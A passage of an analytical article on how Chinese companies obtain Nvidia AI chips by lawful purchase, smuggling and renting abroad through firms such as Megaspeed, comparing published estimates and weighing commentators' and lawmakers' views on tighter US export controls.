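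Smuggled chips are the other alternative, and the rule does not affect those already in China. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached the country. At full rated power, excluding cooling, that would be about 1.2 million H100s in ordinary servers or 770,000 GB300 chips in racks. Even the lower number is more than five times the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly bought, and hundreds of times what reporters have traced through loan documents. The estimate is so far above the documented cases that it needs a detailed explanation of its method before anyone relies on it. If it is even half right, Chinese companies could train very large models at home without renting in Malaysia, although they would still have trouble with repairs and replacements.

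## What commentators concluded about China's access to American chips

In November 2026, commentators argued about what Nvidia had done and what the US should let Chinese companies buy or rent. On the day Jensen Huang resigned, John Moolenaar addressed both in a statement. Tatlow quotes him telling Nvidia to "change its corporate practices" and then telling Congress to pass export-control legislation.

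Whether Nvidia broke US rules and whether those rules were too weak are largely separate questions. The rules may have been too weak even if Nvidia obeyed all of them. If some of its staff knowingly supplied smugglers, prosecutors already have laws against that, and the case for restricting rentals is no stronger. The introductions matter mostly to the argument about policy, because they were probably legal and led to a kind of renting that US rules generally allowed. How much they matter depends on how much of China's computing power comes from renting.

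### How much computing power China gets, and how

Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, a chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by an H100's. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an H20 as 0.15, although the H20's large, fast memory may make it better than an H100 at answering users' questions.

The fullest count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk. Its most reliable figure is for lawful purchases, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Chinese customers bought roughly 198,000 A100s before October 2022, then chips that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy US rules, including almost 1.5 million H20s. These purchases total about 460,000 H100-equivalents.

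Lawful sales have added little to China's supply of American chips. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US agreed to allow H200 sales there in December 2025.

Nobody keeps a register of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total by scaling up from known cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk used that median for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The simulation picks each uncertain number at random from a plausible range, calculates the total and repeats this 200,000 times. The Super Micro indictment raised the median for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

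Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how many chips were smuggled into China. The first method starts with the chips that smugglers allegedly diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces this total for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then scales it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the estimated number of dealers selling restricted chips inside China by what each might sell, which gives 700,000. Combining the two produces a median of 660,000.

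Megaspeed accounts for 111,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents in this estimate, all from the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in its audit. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, according to Grunewald. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went to China. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls to about 171,000.

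The three smuggling estimates also agree partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk used the CNAS median directly, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on the CNAS one.

ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power Chinese companies rent by adding up known clusters abroad, including a very large one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia, and allowing for others that nobody has reported. Its median estimate is just over a million H100-equivalents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated lower and upper limits. The lower limit, 670,000, comes from deals that journalists have reported. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, then removed chips that belong to companies with no cloud business, went to China or serve American AI laboratories. That left about 9 million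 that someone could rent. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit.

| Route | Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | ChinaTalk | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Renting | King | Probably near 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Smuggling through 2025 | ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Smuggling through 2025 | Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
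| Smuggling in 2024 | CNAS | 140,000 (chips) | 10,000 to several hundred thousand (chips) |
| Lawful purchase | ChinaTalk | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | ChinaTalk | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |

ChinaTalk's total is about 2.8 million (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), with renting accounting for 36 per cent and smuggling for 16 per cent. Grunewald similarly concludes that the two together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips and counts what companies own rather than what they rent, puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent. ChinaTalk's total would be about 14 per cent.

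There are two rough checks on the total. A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models and also reached about 2.8 million, though he admits to a lot of guesswork. A reader pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, reasonably close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China.

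### How much of this went to Alibaba through Megaspeed

The batches that Apex ordered from Megaspeed total about 267,000 H100-equivalents, with 77,000 in ordinary servers and 190,000 in the 1,055 Blackwell racks. The total falls to about 121,000 if we count only the Blackwell chips that trade records show reaching Malaysia and assume the ordinary servers arrived. The two totals are equal to 12 and 26 per cent of ChinaTalk's central estimate for renting, and 4 and 9 per cent of all China's computing power, with the smaller percentages corresponding to the smaller total.

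Even the lower figure for what Alibaba got through a single supplier is about three times what all of mainland China has received in licensed H200s, by Grunewald's estimate.

Other rental deals were smaller. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) mentions a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent, another Chinese technology group, access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

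ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data. Such delays are an obstacle to combining chips in several countries, but not to training a model on 18,000 chips in one place. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

### The higher smuggling figures

If claims from late 2026 are right, smuggling is much more important than the earlier estimates suggest. Grunewald, citing The Information, reports that two people who know Alice Huang said she helped arrange the $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Most of the $7.5 billion would then be smuggling, with much less of it left in Southeast Asia for remote use. The shipments would also account for more than a third of Epoch AI's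 median estimate for all smuggling.

$7.5 billion divided by 240,000 chips is $31,250 a chip, or $250,000 for an eight-chip server, almost exactly what Megaspeed paid. Someone may have calculated one figure from the other, in which case the two don't support each other. Reporters have traced only a few thousand of these chips through loan documents.

SemiAnalysis estimates that there are more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains part of the method. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China.

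That gap shows that servers take indirect routes, which is legal for the many servers without restricted chips. The price is better evidence of restricted chips, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues put the value at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

At $400,000 a server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips, which would use less than 0.4 gigawatts. Licensed H200s could account for up to $2 billion of the $11 billion. The public trade data therefore support roughly a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on earlier years and on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

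Juniewicz is more cautious in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, which compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap would buy about 105,000 H100 or H200 chips at Megaspeed's prices. Some of it may come from differences in how the two countries record goods in transit, but smuggling would produce the same pattern.

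US intelligence chief Jay Clayton suggested in November that China had unlawfully obtained restricted chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief seemingly confirms China accessed restricted America-made AI chips* (2026).

### Newsweek: weak controls matter more than the spy

Tatlow argued on November 13 that the truth behind the scandal was likely that US export controls were too soft, an explanation she called "far more boring than zipper problems and espionage." She blamed the Trump administration, which relaxed the controls in 2025 after Jensen Huang and other Nvidia executives lobbied hard for it. She added that Nvidia could sell the chips to its many other customers.

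The size of the rental market supports her argument. Tencent and INF Tech got Blackwell chips with no known help from Alice Huang, and the rules would have let Alibaba rent from someone else if she had never entered the business. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, go further and accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". "Knowingly" is fair, since BIS had been asking about cloud access since 2023. Tan points out that BIS could already have restricted foreign data centres by attaching conditions to chip exports.

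The timing weakens the part of Tatlow's argument that blames Trump. Megaspeed's fastest growth and Apex's $2 billion advance both came while Joe Biden was president, and the controls did little to restrict renting even before anyone relaxed them. Trump's decision to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule mattered later, because that rule might have blocked Megaspeed's GB300 racks.

### The opinion writers: ask what Beijing gains

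*China's Jensen Huang Caper* (Hindustan Times, 2026), an opinion piece published on November 11, warned against "going off half-cocked" before asking how Beijing thinks it benefits. Castro (2026), who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, offered an answer the next day in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, arguing that the US was doing most of the damage to itself. Nvidia had lost its chief executive, its shareholders had lost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Congress was considering restrictions that would hand customers to Chinese chipmakers.

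Like Tatlow's article, both pieces came out before The Information reported the introductions, so none of the three relies on them.

Those losses did not last beyond Jensen Huang's return. Castro's argument about restrictions is more serious. In November 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips, and two months later they discouraged companies from buying H200s. If Beijing wants its companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, it might not mind US restrictions on selling them.

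But Chinese chipmakers can't yet replace what the companies would lose. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. So for the next few years, Beijing probably loses more than it gains from tighter American limits. Castro himself distinguishes between Beijing's long-term plan and what Chinese AI companies need now.

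Even if Beijing benefited, that would not be evidence that it planned the affair, and Congress could not judge from it whether the restrictions are worth having.

### Lawmakers: the affair shows the need for tighter limits

Members of both parties used the scandal to press for tighter limits on technology exports, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nvidia scandal puts US-China AI rivalry under spotlight ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Castro discusses three bills that would have affected Megaspeed in very different ways.

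The Remote Access Security Act would have let BIS require licences for Alibaba's rentals, but only after BIS wrote the rules. The Chip Security Act would require mechanisms that help verify where chips are, which Nvidia needed when it couldn't find 50,000 of them. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block certain chip sales to countries of concern such as China, but it would have done little about Megaspeed, which ordered its chips for Southeast Asia.

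BIS has since acted on foreign data centres without waiting for Congress. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation called them a key pathway for Chinese AI laboratories. Lawmakers can reasonably reply that the biggest remaining gap is in the United States. Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating in the US is not an export, even if its parent is Chinese. He warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese companies towards American data centres.

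The gap may also help smugglers. CBS News found records showing that Chinese-owned companies in the US had leased or sold Nvidia chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to US firms owned by Chinese companies* (2026). Nanos and colleagues believe that the US is the largest source of re-exported chips.

The case for new laws is weaker when it relies on smuggling, which is already illegal. The RealClearPolitics headline *Megaspeed Proves Congress Must Act on Chip Security* (2026) also overstates the evidence, since nobody has proved that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Over three weeks in 2026, prosecutors charged six men under existing law with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, CyberScoop reported. Location tracking would help them find more cases. But BIS already struggles to enforce the rules on hardware, according to government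 auditors cited by Tan, and checking who rents computing power would add to its work.

Tighter limits could also hurt the US. When the US extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, and American weapons makers need them. The two governments backed down under a one-year truce, but Beijing could restrict exports again.

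### Nvidia: sales keep China dependent on American technology

Jensen Huang has long argued against what the lawmakers want. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that he persuaded Trump to lift an earlier chip ban by arguing that the US is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if China has none. By May 2026, Tan was describing a broader version of this argument, in which access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology. Engineers who write programs for Nvidia's chips and software have to redo a lot of work to switch.

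This argument would justify the introductions just as well as direct sales. If Alibaba rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, its engineers keep using Nvidia's software, and Alibaba has less reason to pay for an alternative.

Chinese companies depend on American chips. The Wall Street Journal's *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* (2026) describes the November cut-off as a blow to Beijing's AI ambitions, and it would not be one if these companies could easily switch to other chips.

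Alibaba also illustrates the argument's weakness. While it was renting Nvidia chips through Megaspeed, its own chip business, T-Head, was selling an estimated 470,000 AI chips. Those chips are slow, together equal to only about 70,500 H100s, but access to Nvidia's hardware did not stop Alibaba from developing them. Beijing is also determined to have its own chip industry. Tatlow reports that hundreds of thousands of chips are stuck in Hong Kong, unable to enter mainland China. The American Enterprise Institute, which published Scissors and Wong's article, ran another in November headlined "You Can’t Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab".

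Nvidia's argument also leaves out that the factories and memory suppliers that make H200s could make faster chips for American customers instead. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 Blackwell chips. By its estimate, the US gives up 1.7 times as much processing power as China gains. The institute assumes that suppliers can't make any more of the memory both chips need, so the US would lose less as memory production grows.

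Commentators disagree about what the United States gains from China's dependence on American chips. Supporters of the controls quoted by Tan think that renting the chips gives Chinese companies time to catch up with American ones, whether or not they stay loyal to Nvidia. Dependence also lets Washington threaten to cut off cloud access, but Tan warns that it can carry out that threat only once, and that doing so may speed up China's effort to replace American chips. Washington began restricting access in November. Alibaba's next large Qwen models should provide some evidence of whether Washington acted too early. If Alibaba can train them on Chinese chips without falling further behind, it was less dependent on Nvidia than Jensen Huang claimed.
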